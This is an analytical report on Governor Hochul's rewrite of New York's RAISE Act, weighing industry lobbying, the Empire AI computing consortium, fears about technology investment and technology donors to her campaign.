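Industry representatives wrote to Hochul, hired lobbyists and helped raise money for her campaign. This shows that the industry had access to her, but showing influence would require evidence that she would have decided differently without these efforts. Axios comes closest to asserting such influence. Its report on the signing states that technology and AI lobbyists "were able to negotiate changes" that brought the bill closer to SB 53, but it doesn't name the lobbyists or describe any meetings. Andrews writes more cautiously that the changes came after industry pressure "collided" with the sponsors' aims.

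Hochul's objection that the RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity" also resembles complaints in the industry's letters. Hedger had called the bill's standards "perilously ambiguous", and the AI Alliance had called them vague. But a lawyer on Hochul's own staff could easily have objected to a ban on "unreasonable risk" for the same reason.

Better evidence would be a draft that a company or lobbyist sent to Hochul's office before 9 December, which one could compare with the redline, or an account from someone on her staff. The health-data coalition wrote that many of its members had submitted "detailed analyses and redlines" on the health-data bill, so similar documents could plausibly exist for the RAISE Act. Gounardes dealt with her staff directly, but he told the San Francisco Public Press only that they insisted on California's approach, not who had persuaded them. Since New York does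 not publish its negotiations over chapter amendments, the lack of a document showing industry influence is not much of a defense for Hochul.

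## Empire AI and the state's own stake in AI computing

New York had been building its own AI computers for more than a year when the RAISE Act passed. Hochul proposed the project, Empire AI, in January 2024 and has promoted it at nearly every stage since. With a large AI project to protect, she might have had her own reason to soften a law on AI developers, whether or not any lobbyist asked her to.

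Empire AI gives academic researchers access to shared supercomputers at the University at Buffalo, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). The founding statute, the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), calls for a state-owned computing center to advance the "ethical and public interest uses" of AI. A separate nonprofit corporation, the consortium, runs the center.

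The consortium began with seven members: SUNY, the City University of New York, Columbia, Cornell, New York University (NYU), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, a research center of the Simons Foundation. Mount Sinai's medical school, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester joined in 2025.

Hochul and the legislature set requirements for the board's size and makeup. After new members joined, Empire AI said the board had 14 voting members and two advisory members. Universities hold most of the seats. Empire AI's *Governance* lists Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP and a donor to the project, as chair, and says the Simons Foundation and a state technology agency send observers. Elizabeth Fine, Hochul's former counsel, is also a member. The two at-large seats went to Kim Hazelwood, who has held leadership roles at Meta and Intel,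 and Howard Morgan, a venture capital investor.

### How researchers get time on the machines

Professors apply through their own university, and Columbia University's *Empire AI* describes the process there. Each institution receives 700,000 "service units" a year. An hour on one processor uses one unit on Alpha, the first machine, and two on Beta, the newer one. An approved Columbia project can start with up to 2,000 units, enough to run eight Beta processors for about five days. The price is $1,000, and Columbia pays half. Researchers who use up their units can still submit jobs to a free queue, but other users' work takes priority.

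Demand for Empire AI's computing exceeds supply. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information* tells unsuccessful applicants that there were "many more proposals than the system can support". On Alpha, the scheduling software prioritizes sharing the system fairly among member institutions over running jobs in the order they arrive, as Arias explains in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*.

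By November 2025 the consortium had supported 139 projects, according to *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), which the consulting firm HR&A Advisors prepared for a group called Friends of Empire AI. The projects range from battery chemistry to prostate cancer detection. Thomas Grant of the University at Buffalo, for example, is building a model that predicts how proteins change shape, which could help researchers design drugs. One round of training used to take his team three months, and on Alpha it takes a day or two.

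### Where the money came from

The 2024 plan totaled just over $400 million. Governor Hochul's office broke this down in *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) into a $250 million state capital grant, $25 million from SUNY over ten years, and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private donors. The state grant and SUNY's contribution make up the $275 million that Hochul usually described as the state's investment.

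The Simons Foundation also supplied Alpha and some expert staff, so research could begin in October 2024, long before the state had a building ready. Hochul's office called this a philanthropic contribution. *Loeb Guides Consortium in Formation and Launch of Empire AI* (2024), from the consortium's lawyers at Loeb & Loeb, mentions that the firm drafted agreements for a loan of equipment, so the foundation may have lent at least some of the hardware rather than donated it.

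In May 2025 the legislature approved another $90 million in the fiscal 2026 budget. The new members were to add $50 million and SUNY another $25 million over ten years, according to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium*. This took the total above $500 million, including up to $340 million in state capital funding, according to Nealon's (2025) *Empire AI, housed at UB, awarded $40 million, Gov. Hochul says*. Hochul announced the $40 million for Beta on 26 June 2025, two weeks after the legislature passed the RAISE Act.

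Beta came fully online in August 2026. Governor Hochul's office said in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) that Beta had 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models and 40 times its capacity for inference, which means running trained models. More than 300 projects were waiting to use it.

These multiples compare Beta with Alpha as it was in 2024, when it had 104 processors. Alpha has since grown to 192, so Beta's advantage over the machine researchers were using in 2026 is smaller. The consortium's prices also imply a more modest gain. In setting them, the consortium counts each of Beta's 288 processors as worth two of Alpha's, which would make Beta between five and six times as powerful as the original Alpha. But prices may not reflect performance, and the gain probably varies with the task.

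The permanent building, for a third system called Gamma, has been delayed repeatedly. In February 2025, Empire AI (2025) still planned to finish it in 2026. Hochul broke ground on 19 November 2026, and the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) gives an opening date of late summer 2028. The costs below are HR&A Advisors' estimates.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
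|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | October 2024 | August 2026 | Late summer 2028, if on time |
| Construction and equipment | $14 million | $42 million | $140 million |
| Stated power | 243rd in the world at launch | 11 times the original Alpha, for training | At least 5 times Alpha and Beta |

### Why Hochul wanted it

Hochul has often described AI as a race. "Whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next chapter of history," she said in April 2024, according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*, and she wanted New York to win. That month she also told industry leaders that the state was having its "Erie Canal moment", according to WSKG's *Artificial intelligence initiative could be New York State's next Erie Canal* (2024). The canal opened in 1825 and helped make New York City the country's leading port. In 2025 Hochul spoke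 of a race with China.

Hochul's office argued in 2024 that large technology companies controlled too much of the computing power behind AI, which left researchers, public interest groups and small companies behind and had "enormous implications for AI safety and society at large". When she announced the money for Beta, she praised institutions "focused on purpose, not profit". She again contrasted good with profit at the groundbreaking in November 2026, according to BTPM's *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus* (2026).

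These arguments have opposite implications for the RAISE Act. A governor who thinks her state is in a race will tend to see a strict law as a handicap, but if she thinks a few companies have too much control over AI, she should welcome strict rules for them. Hochul used both arguments, often in the same speech or press release, so it's unclear from her statements about Empire AI which one guided her in December 2025.

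The expected economic return is harder to estimate than her speeches suggest. HR&A Advisors calculate that Empire AI could add $266 million a year to the value of research in New York. They assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.2 percentage points across all the research spending they attribute to three broad industries in the state, about $22 billion. They then credited the whole gain to Empire AI, provided its tools become standard in those industries. A machine with 288 processors is unlikely to have that much effect. The more certain benefits are small. Building all three systems supports nearly 200 jobs a year between 2024 and 2027.

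### What the June bill would have cost Empire AI

The June bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent a total of more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Distilled models could count as frontier models at a much lower cost, but their developers still had to meet that minimum. Beta cost $40 million to buy, and hundreds of projects share it. But the bill counted computing at average cloud prices rather than the price of the hardware, so the value of time on the machines is a fairer comparison. Alpha and Beta together deliver 6.3 million service units a year, according to Columbia University, at 50 cents each, for a total of $3.15 million. At this rate, the consortium would need almost 32 years to reach $100 million, even if it devoted every processor on both machines to frontier models. Commercial prices are higher, but even at ten times the consortium's rate it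 would take more than three years.

Unless it was distilled from a frontier model, a model also had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to count as a frontier model, and that was far out of Empire AI's reach too. If each of Beta's processors sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a realistic speed for training, the whole machine would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations a year and need 11 years to reach the threshold. Gamma might reach it in about two years, but only if the consortium turned away all other users.

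Universities engaged in academic research were exempt in any case. Read strictly, that exemption might not have covered Empire AI, because the nonprofit that runs the machines is not a university. The enacted law exempts the consortium by name. This is the clearest sign that someone in Albany had Empire AI in mind during the rewrite, but Hochul could have requested that one clause without changing the rest of the bill. She protected the project in a similar way in July 2026, when she paused state permits for new very large data centers. According to Columbia University, her order excludes research facilities, including Empire AI.

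Hochul's revenue threshold suited the universities less well than the test it replaced, so she probably did not design it with Empire AI's members in mind. Columbia and NYU each take in billions of dollars a year. Without an exemption, either would become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the training cost only $20 million.

The state would have a more direct conflict of interest if frontier developers paid for Empire AI or rented its machines. Hochul's office has named the Simons Foundation, Secunda and his family foundation as donors, and users get access through the member institutions. Nvidia sold the consortium Beta's processors, but that sale did not depend on the terms of the RAISE Act. Some business use is possible, since the New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024) requires annual public reports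 that name private partners and count the small businesses with access. There is almost no evidence that Hochul weakened the bill to protect Empire AI, though that could change if the first report, due in May 2027, shows a large role for a company that the June bill would have covered.

Legislators approved the extra $90 million for Empire AI in May 2025 and passed the RAISE Act the next month, so most of them evidently thought the state could both fund AI research and regulate the largest developers.

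### NYU, Cornell and the AI Alliance

NYU and Cornell belong to Empire AI and to the AI Alliance, the group that warned in advertisements that the bill would stifle job growth. They have 43 of the 139 Empire AI projects that HR&A Advisors counted. If they had opposed the bill, Hochul would have had reason to listen, because she needed their money and researchers to make Empire AI work.

But neither university appears to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act. The Alliance also promotes open-source AI research, which gives universities reasons to join unrelated to legislation in Albany. Administrators may not have known about the advertisements, or they may have disliked them but not wanted to quarrel publicly with IBM and Meta.

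The universities had an indirect interest in the June bill. Few academics can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many adapt models that companies publish for anyone to download. The Alliance had asked legislators to allow for such releases. If the bill had made Meta more reluctant to publish its models, researchers using Empire AI's machines would have had fewer models to adapt. The universities could reasonably have made this argument to Hochul themselves, but there is no public sign that they did.

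### A shared project with Tech:NYC

Empire AI linked Hochul more closely to Tech:NYC, which later asked her to adopt California's text. In its *Memo of Support* in early 2024, Tech:NYC urged the legislature to give the project the full $250 million Hochul had proposed. That March, University at Buffalo (2024) quoted an Assembly member who applauded Hochul, Tech:NYC and the consortium for their "collective vision". A later Civic Hall event, *An Insider Look at Empire AI*, was advertised as an audience with "the architects of Empire AI". The speakers included Samuels and Carolyn Dee, an assistant secretary for technology in Hochul's office.

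Tech:NYC used the project's success as an argument about regulation. In May 2025, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the $90 million expansion and, in the same statement, called for "common-sense regulations that won't stifle growth". On 18 June, six days after the RAISE Act passed, Tech:NYC (2025) warned that bills including the Act "would squander our state's position as a leader in AI". Hochul had been telling voters for more than a year that she was building that position.

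This doesn't amount to a conflict of interest, because Tech:NYC was helping Hochul with a public project she already wanted, but it does make general sympathy with the industry more plausible. By the time the bill reached her desk, her staff had worked with Samuels for almost two years and agreed with Samuels that New York's lead in AI was valuable and easy to lose. People tend to believe warnings from allies, so Tech:NYC may have needed less pressure to persuade Hochul than the American Innovators Network would have. How much this mattered is uncertain, but if Lapowsky's sources are right that the redline did not reflect some of Tech:NYC's preferences, the relationship did not give Tech:NYC control over the text.

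### Public computing as an alternative to the companies

Empire AI could also have made Hochul more willing to regulate. Empire AI's *Who We Are* says that big technology companies are "cornering the market" in computing power and presents the consortium as a remedy. Grant told HR&A Advisors that without Empire AI, his team would have had to rely on commercial cloud services such as Amazon's or Google's. The state also plans to use Empire AI's computing power to scrutinize the industry, through a new research center at Binghamton University that will test powerful AI systems, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

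California's legislators combined the two policies in a single law, SB 53, which regulates frontier developers and requires the state to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. They evidently thought a state could support academic AI research and supervise the largest companies at the same time.

Still, Empire AI offers an alternative to renting computers from technology companies, not to the companies themselves. It cannot train a frontier model from scratch, and Hochul never presented it as hostile to business. In 2024 she promised that it would "launch new companies and products", and her office expected universities to use it to incubate AI startups. She seems to have wanted to help smaller players catch up with the largest technology companies.

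The revenue threshold fits that aim fairly well, since it spares a new laboratory the main duties until it has substantial sales. The rest of the rewrite does not fit it. Hochul also cut the maximum fines for the largest developers by 90 percent and dropped the clause that could have stopped them from releasing a dangerous model. Neither change helped a university or a startup too small for the June bill to cover.

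## Whether the bill threatened technology investment in New York

Empire AI was small beside the private investment Hochul was trying to attract. The largest project came from Micron, a memory-chip maker, which in October 2022 chose Clay, a suburb of Syracuse, for up to four factories that could cost $100 billion over twenty years or more. New York offered up to $5.5 billion in tax credits under a program Hochul had signed into law that August. Micron receives the credits only as it builds and hires. In a press release published by Oswego County Today, *Schumer Celebrates Micron’s First Concrete Pour As Another Major Step Forward* (2026), Senator Chuck Schumer gives more of the credit for the project to the federal CHIPS and Science Act, which he says sealed Micron's choice. He predicts upwards of 50,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and other local businesses.

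Micron's chip plant in Clay was the biggest private investment of Hochul's governorship, but most of it was still only promised when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. *Micron celebrates faster-than-expected progress at Clay chip fab plant* (Abbott, 2026) reports that the company first poured concrete there in July 2026, months ahead of schedule. Micron expects the plant to produce its first wafers in 2030, according to *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026).

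Edwards Vacuum, a supplier to chip factories, has finished a smaller project, a $319 million plant that opened in October 2026 at STAMP, an industrial park in rural Genesee County. Fanelli (2026), in *Edwards Vacuum opens $319 million plant at Genesee County's STAMP*, reports that Edwards is the first tenant to start operating there, more than twenty years after the county created the site.

Factories and data centers both need a lot of electricity. For Micron, the utility National Grid plans eight high-voltage lines, two for each factory, and a two-mile gas pipeline, according to *National Grid expands service for Micron site in Clay* (2026). In June 2025 Hochul told the state's power authority to develop at least one gigawatt of new nuclear capacity upstate. Large private data centers were slower to arrive. The hydrogen company Plug Power didn't announce its $142 million sale of land at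 STAMP to Stream Data Centers until July 2026, on the eve of Hochul's pause on permits for the largest data centers, according to Ashley's *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (2026).

AI companies, meanwhile, were opening offices in Manhattan. The New York City Economic Development Corporation's *NYC AI 2025 Report* (2025) noted that OpenAI had just moved into the Puck Building and that Google, Meta, IBM, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had opened a combined 6 million square feet in recent years. The corporation most emphasized the city's supply of skilled workers and graduates, which a safety law would not reduce.

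### The supercomputer that never came to Buffalo

Hochul's best-known AI deal with a private company had already failed by the time she rewrote the bill. When she presented Empire AI in January 2024, she also announced that Tesla would install a $500 million supercomputer called Dojo at its Buffalo factory, the local television station WGRZ reported. Tesla planned to use it to train self-driving software.

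Tesla's *Letter of intent* to the state set weak terms and was not binding. It proposed that the company spend $350 million by the end of 2025 and the rest by the end of 2029, and that its rent double if it fell short. But the new agreement would begin only once Tesla had delivered equipment, started construction and spent its first $175 million, so the company would not have owed the higher rent if it had never started building.

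In August 2025 Elon Musk shut down Dojo in favor of another supercomputer in Austin, Texas. WRVO's *NY talks over Tesla Buffalo plant sputter in ‘fits and starts’* (2025) reports that this upset two years of talks over the lease on Tesla's Buffalo factory. The state had spent almost $1 billion on the factory under Hochul's predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, and rents it to Tesla for $1 a year. In return Tesla promised 3,460 jobs across New York, but it reported 2,883 at the end of 2024. Liberals urged Hochul to enforce penalties of up to $41.2 million, and her administration declined. In November 2025 Kevin Younis, chief operating officer of the state's economic development agency, said New York still wanted some kind of computer in Buffalo, whatever chips it used.

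Musk's decision came two months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, but WRVO attributes it to a change in Tesla's AI strategy. The episode could still have influenced Hochul by showing her how easily a company could drop a promised project and how reluctant the state was to punish a large employer for doing so.

### The industry's best argument

The strongest economic argument against the June bill was that it could hurt startups it did not regulate. Startups, like many academics, often build on open models from developers such as Meta. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or monitor how people use them. The bill prohibited deployments that posed an "unreasonable risk" but did not define that standard, and a mistake could have cost a developer millions in fines. A cautious developer might have kept its open models out of New York.

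In its June letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance predicted that developers would forbid New York companies to use their models, and that those companies would have to pay for an alternative or make do with outdated technology. It also warned that the bill would damage the state's reputation among entrepreneurs and investors. This argument does not depend on any New York startup meeting the bill's thresholds.

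The complaints about liability were weaker. Hedger pointed out on NetChoice's behalf that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter signed by NetChoice, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and seven others, made a similar comparison. But the June text already counted other people's misuse against a developer only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. Victims could not use the bill to sue. The CCIA also told Hochul that the bill would eliminate the legal protections developers use to manage this risk, but no clause in the text that passed did so, and the text expressly let developers argue that someone else was to blame.

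(The joint letter also complains that the early bill exempted Empire AI. The exemption in the enacted law therefore revived an idea that predated Hochul's rewrite, which makes it weaker evidence of her own priorities.)

About thirty investors signed *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), published by Empire Report on 29 May. They included Fred Wilson and nine colleagues from Union Square Ventures, a leading New York firm, and Ron Conway of SV Angel. They warned that AI companies would choose to build in states with friendlier rules. Their most specific objection was to annual outside audits, which they said would delay products and favor large companies because there were too few qualified auditors. That objection was reasonable, and the bill the legislature passed two weeks later had no audit requirement.

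### What the job figures count

The advertisements made much larger claims and gave no sources for them. The American Innovators Network said on its campaign page that "hundreds of thousands of New York jobs are at risk", but warned of "thousands" in advertisements on X quoted by Transformer. Leading the Future said in its first advertisements against Bores that the Act would "crush jobs", according to Axios. Field reports that the AI Alliance said in its campaign that the bill would slow an "ecosystem powering 400,000 high-tech jobs".

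The 400,000 figure probably comes from HR&A Advisors' *New York City Tech Ecosystem* (2022), which also uses the word "ecosystem" and counts 369,000 jobs. Tech:NYC and Google helped produce that study. Koczak, a research specialist at the state's Department of Labor, compared its count with those of the state comptroller and the Center for an Urban Future, a think tank, and found that each defined a technology job differently.

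| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 369,000 (2021) | HR&A Advisors | Everyone working for technology companies in New York City, plus technology workers at other companies |
| 321,280 (2021) | State comptroller | Jobs across the state connected with computer systems, software, communications equipment, the internet and biotechnology |
| 194,000 (2021) | Center for an Urban Future | Jobs at technology companies in New York City |
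| More than 40,000 (2025) | NYCEDC | "AI-ready" workers in New York City |

The highest figure includes workers such as a human resources employee at Grubhub and an engineering manager at United Airlines, both HR&A Advisors' own examples. Even NYCEDC's much smaller figure is based on workers' skills, and many of those workers presumably have employers that will never train a frontier model.

All four figures are counts of people with jobs, and none is an estimate of how many jobs New York might have lost because of the bill. To make that estimate, opponents would have needed to know how many people frontier developers employed in the state and what share of those jobs the bill would have moved or eliminated, but the campaigns provided neither number.

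### Who the bill would have covered

A company could not have avoided the bill by moving out of New York, because the June text applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If OpenAI had closed its office in the Puck Building, it would have had the same duties, because New Yorkers would still have been using ChatGPT. To avoid them, it would have had to withdraw its models from New York, one of the richest markets in the world.

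A developer could have avoided the bill by developing and running its model outside New York, but only if it also kept the model away from New York users. Few companies would want to build a frontier model and not sell it in New York.

NetChoice and the other signatories of the joint letter in May complained that the bill reached developers "irrespective of their physical location". Yet a month later, NetChoice told Hochul that the state's approach would put "New York-based companies at a competitive disadvantage". Both statements could be true only if New York companies suffered indirectly, for example by losing access to open models.

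Very few companies could have met the spending test. Field names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and DeepSeek as developers the law covers, although DeepSeek may have spent too little to fall under the June version. Transformer lists Safe Superintelligence as another likely case. None of these companies has its headquarters in New York.

The city's startups were far from the bill's threshold for a large developer, which was more than $100 million in spending on computing. According to the investors' letter, New York had more than 2,000 AI startups, and its AI companies had raised over $27 billion since 2019. That averages roughly $13.5 million per company to cover all expenses, including computing, though a few had raised far more.

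Opponents often described this test wrongly. The American Innovators Network wrote that the $100 million included "all of the research" behind a model, but the bill counted only computing for final training runs. The network also warned that more efficient training would bring smaller companies under the bill, but cheaper training would have had the opposite effect, since a model that cost less than $100 million to train fell outside the main definition. Morgan Lewis' *New York seeks to raise the bar on AI regulation* (2025) suggested that the cost of keeping test records might push small startups and research organizations out of the market, and Chamber of Progress, quoted in the National Law Review, called the bill "an eviction notice" to startups. Hardly any of these startups and organizations would have had to keep those records.

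The bill placed no duties on chip makers or data-center operators unless they trained frontier models themselves. Micron makes memory chips, and Stream provides buildings and power. Google and Meta run data centers, but the bill would have covered them as developers wherever they put their servers. Micron has since raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion through 2035, citing demand from AI (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). That increase is weak evidence about the RAISE Act's effect on investment, because the bill gave Micron no duties.

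### Whether any company changed its plans

No company appears to have said publicly that the RAISE Act changed an investment decision. The letters and advertisements do not name an office that a developer would close or a project that it would cancel. This is imperfect evidence, since a founder who chooses Boston over Brooklyn has no reason to announce it, and Hochul softened the law before companies had to comply. But companies with large projects do tell states when a law gets in their way. In its letter about Buffalo, Tesla said New York's limits on its car sales had made the old job targets unrealistic. It offered 250 more jobs for every five additional stores the state allowed, up to 500 jobs. No opponent of the RAISE Act is known to have made Hochul an offer or threat that specific.

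Investment did not fall after the bill passed either. New York City companies raised $31.1 billion in venture capital in 2025, about a quarter more than in 2024, according to Startup Genome, a research firm. Three days before Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) wrote that the technology sector was driving the city's economy. Despite predictions that the bill would be ruinous, six months of uncertainty over it did no visible harm. The AI boom may have hidden some damage, though, and investors may have expected a veto or a rewrite.

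### The sponsors' reply

Bores, who had worked at the data company Palantir and several startups and had a master's degree that covered machine learning, disputed that safety rules were bad for business. He told Transformer that developers have a strong incentive to take shortcuts on safety when they need to raise money or meet quarterly targets, and that a legal minimum would assure each developer that its competitors had to meet the same standard. On this argument, the bill would have protected careful companies from being undercut by competitors that took such shortcuts.

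Transformer also reports that startups and investors were among the bill's supporters, but it does not name them. The investors who opposed the bill signed their names, and many were prominent in New York. The sponsors could fairly say that the industry was divided, but Hochul could see more clearly who would be unhappy if she signed the bill unchanged. Gounardes was less interested in reassuring the opposing investors. City & State (2025) reported that in June he answered the American Innovators Network by saying that the technology figures spending the most were those "who bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign". That may have helped with Democratic colleagues, but it did not address the economic argument.

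### What Hochul could reasonably have feared

Hochul had little reason to fear that the bill would threaten Micron or hundreds of thousands of jobs. Her staff could have seen from the bill's definitions that it did not cover chip factories and that a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

She had better reason to worry about the state's reputation. Founders and investors rarely read bills, and they often rely on people they trust for advice on where to build a company. If Wilson and Conway thought New York was becoming hostile to AI, some founders would believe them, even though the letter's main complaint was out of date. Opponents of the bill made this more likely by spending months telling people that New York was about to drive startups away. Matching California's law was a quick way to answer that charge, since an investor comparing the two states' laws would then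 find little difference.

Fear of losing investment can explain some of Hochul's changes better than others. The revenue threshold reassured small companies and their backers, even if few of them needed it. Removing the deployment prohibition met the most serious economic objection, the possible loss of open models. The fear does much less to explain why she wanted to cut the fines, because a company that can spend more than $100 million on computing is unlikely to choose its offices based on the size of a fine.

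## Technology donors: who gave to Hochul and what followed

While the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's decision, both supporters and opponents of the bill raised money for her 2026 campaign. Supporters held a fundraiser in October 2025, which Bores helped host. Two prominent opponents later helped her raise money in San Francisco. In December she proposed a text much closer to what the opponents wanted.

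Hochul's critics found this suspicious. But most of the technology money that researchers have traced to her campaign came from people who probably wanted her to sign the June bill as it stood, so the known figures don't fit the explanation that she simply sided with the biggest donors.

### The two fundraisers

The first event was on 3 October at a Manhattan restaurant. It drew high-profile AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000, according to a New York Times report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. LittleSis (2026), a research group that tracks political giving by wealthy people and companies, notes that Bores co-hosted it with Jack O'Donnell, a Buffalo lobbyist who appears to have steered many of the AI donations to Hochul.

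Bores was raising money for the person who would decide whether his bill became law. His run for Congress, which he announced seventeen days later, gave him another reason to want her goodwill. Newsom had signed SB 53 four days before the event, so Hochul now had a milder law she could copy.

The San Francisco fundraising is less well documented. A later Times report, retold by the San Francisco Public Press, said Hochul traveled there to raise money with help from Ron Conway and Julie Samuels. Conway, an investor, had signed the May letter against New York's AI bills and was a principal backer of Leading the Future. Dayen, writing just after the redline, attributed the fundraising to Conway and Tech:NYC and placed it "in recent weeks," but did not make clear whether they had held one event or several. Neither the Times nor Dayen gave a total for the money raised.

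Samuels had changed what she was asking for. In June, when Tech:NYC opposed the bill outright, she told WRVO (2025) that the group's members, who include Google and Meta, would prefer a national standard. If states did regulate AI, the group wanted rules for particular uses, such as health care decisions, instead of a blanket law on models. California's SB 53 is also a blanket law on models, so when she asked for its text in the fall, she was probably accepting the milder of two laws she didn't want.

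Hochul had shown some sympathy for matching rules across states before the October event. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* collects her earlier public remarks. In August she spoke of seeking a balance on the bill, and in September she said "it's hard when one state has a set of rules, another state does", though she added that many companies should be adopting such controls themselves. The idea of a shared standard therefore did not come from the San Francisco donors, though they may have made her more confident in it.

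### What LittleSis counted

A person can give a candidate for governor of New York up to $18,000, down from $69,000 in Hochul's first race, according to City & State's *Hochul has $20 million war chest as she campaigns for reelection* (2026). *Legal 'loophole' helps NY Gov. Kathy Hochul, Bruce Blakeman raise millions* (Campbell, 2026) puts the limit at $9,000, which is consistent with this because the state allows that amount for the primary and again for the general election. A corporation can give a candidate $5,000.

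LittleSis studied the filing for 12 July 2025 to 11 January 2026, a period that includes both fundraisers, the redline and the signing. Its researchers looked up every donor who gave Hochul at least $5,000 and matched smaller donors against lists they had compiled in earlier elections. They sorted the donors by industry. They identified 450 donors who gave about $3.5 million, or 66% of the $5.3 million she reported raising.

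The technology industry ranked fourth among the industries that gave to Hochul, after real estate, entertainment and finance. LittleSis found at least $270,500 from 27 technology donors, including $202,000 from 17 donors connected with AI. Technology donors gave about 5% of everything Hochul raised in those six months, and those connected with AI gave about 4%. Real estate donors gave almost $668,000. The Jacobs family, casino owners from Buffalo, gave $69,500, more than twice the combined gifts that LittleSis lists from Google employees, Microsoft's president and Meta.

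Many of the AI donors that LittleSis lists work on reducing the dangers of AI or belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe. LittleSis, however, treats the AI donations as money from an industry seeking favors. The table groups these gifts by the donors' affiliations.

| Donors | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
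| Researchers on AI safety and policy, two of them formerly at OpenAI | 6 | $83,000 |
| Anthropic employees | 3 | $46,000 |
| Software engineers at other companies who post on effective altruism forums | 2 | $36,000 |
| Staff of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds AI safety work, and of a careers charity close to it | 3 | $30,000 |
| OpenAI executives | 2 | $10,000 |
| Other AI and data-center businesses | 3 | $15,000 |
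| Google employees, Microsoft's president and Meta | 4 | $30,500 |
| All listed technology gifts | 23 | $250,500 |

The first four groups gave $195,000, or 78% of the listed total. Their members include Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI and gave the maximum of $18,000. The OpenAI executives, Chris Lehane and Ann O'Leary, gave $5,000 each. Kent Walker, one of Google's most senior executives, gave $9,000, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave $7,500. Meta gave $5,000 as a company.

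LittleSis does not record what each donor thought of the RAISE Act. Their jobs and Bores's role in the October event suggest that most of the first four groups supported it, and at least one donor among them said so publicly. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, posted the day Bores announced his campaign, this donor praised him for having "fought tooth and nail" to pass the bill. The post approvingly quotes another writer's view that the bill was not enough on its own but was an important improvement.

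The three Anthropic employees are harder to classify, because they worked for a company that the bill would have regulated. According to Andrews, both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the law after it was signed. The pattern holds even if one counts these three as industry donors, since the other eleven still gave $149,000, compared with $101,500 from everyone else on the list.

LittleSis reports $202,000 in AI-related gifts from 17 donors, but the gifts it lists add up to $220,000 from 19. Removing one gift of $18,000 would correct the sum but not the number of donors, and no two gifts on the list add up to $18,000. The broader technology total is consistent with the list, exceeding the AI-related gifts by $20,000 and four donors, so the mistake is probably in the AI subtotal. It is too small to change which side gave more.

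### The missing San Francisco money

The study's larger weakness is that the San Francisco donors are hard to find in it. Without the fourteen donors in the first four groups, LittleSis's technology total is only $75,500, given by 13 donors. That is the most LittleSis could trace to the rest of the industry over six months, including any donations made at Conway and Samuels's request.

The San Francisco fundraising may have brought in less than the Bores event. But LittleSis may also have counted venture capitalists under finance, a sector that gave Hochul about $404,000, or missed guests who gave less than $5,000. Others may have given to the state party, whose accounts LittleSis did not examine. Dayen calls Conway a recent donor to Hochul's campaign, but LittleSis does not name him among her donors. The list therefore omits at least one important opponent of the bill, though one gift within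 the legal limit could not make up the difference between the two sides.

The San Francisco Public Press also reports that the super PAC Leading the Future donated to Hochul's reelection campaign. This is probably a mistake. *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule* (Bragg and Garber, 2026) explains that super PACs cannot give money directly to candidates, and LittleSis, which reviewed every donor of $5,000 or more, names no such gift. The claim most likely arose because Conway backed the super PAC and also gave to Hochul.

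### Money through the state party

Donors in New York can support a governor through the state party as well as the candidate's own committee. *Donor strategies in New York governor election* (Roy, 2026) reports that a donor can give up to $138,600 to a state party's main account, the highest such limit in the country. The party also has a "housekeeping" account that can accept gifts of any size. This account is meant to pay for offices and staff rather than campaigns, but Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a group that monitors campaign money, called the system "an end run around our campaign finance laws".

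Hochul raises money for both her campaign and the state Democratic Party. The table combines figures from Spectrum News' *Gov. Hochul raises $4 million for reelection bid* (2025), Russell's *Hochul Raises $12M for Campaign, Dem Committee* (2026), and BTPM's *Buffalo Bills owners stuff Hochul campaign coffers after stadium support*.

| Period | Hochul's campaign | State Democratic Party |
|---|---|---|
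| First half of 2025 | More than $4 million | More than $7 million |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | $5.45 million | $6.5 million |
| January to July 2026 | $5.8 million | $11.4 million |

The party took in more than Hochul's campaign in every period, so LittleSis's study leaves out more than half of the money raised for her and her party while she was deciding on the RAISE Act. Her campaign told Roy that she had raised $71 million since 2023, but her own committee accounts for only about half of that, so the rest presumably went to the party. A technology investor who wanted to help her substantially would have had good reason to give to the party, which could accept a check almost eight times as large.

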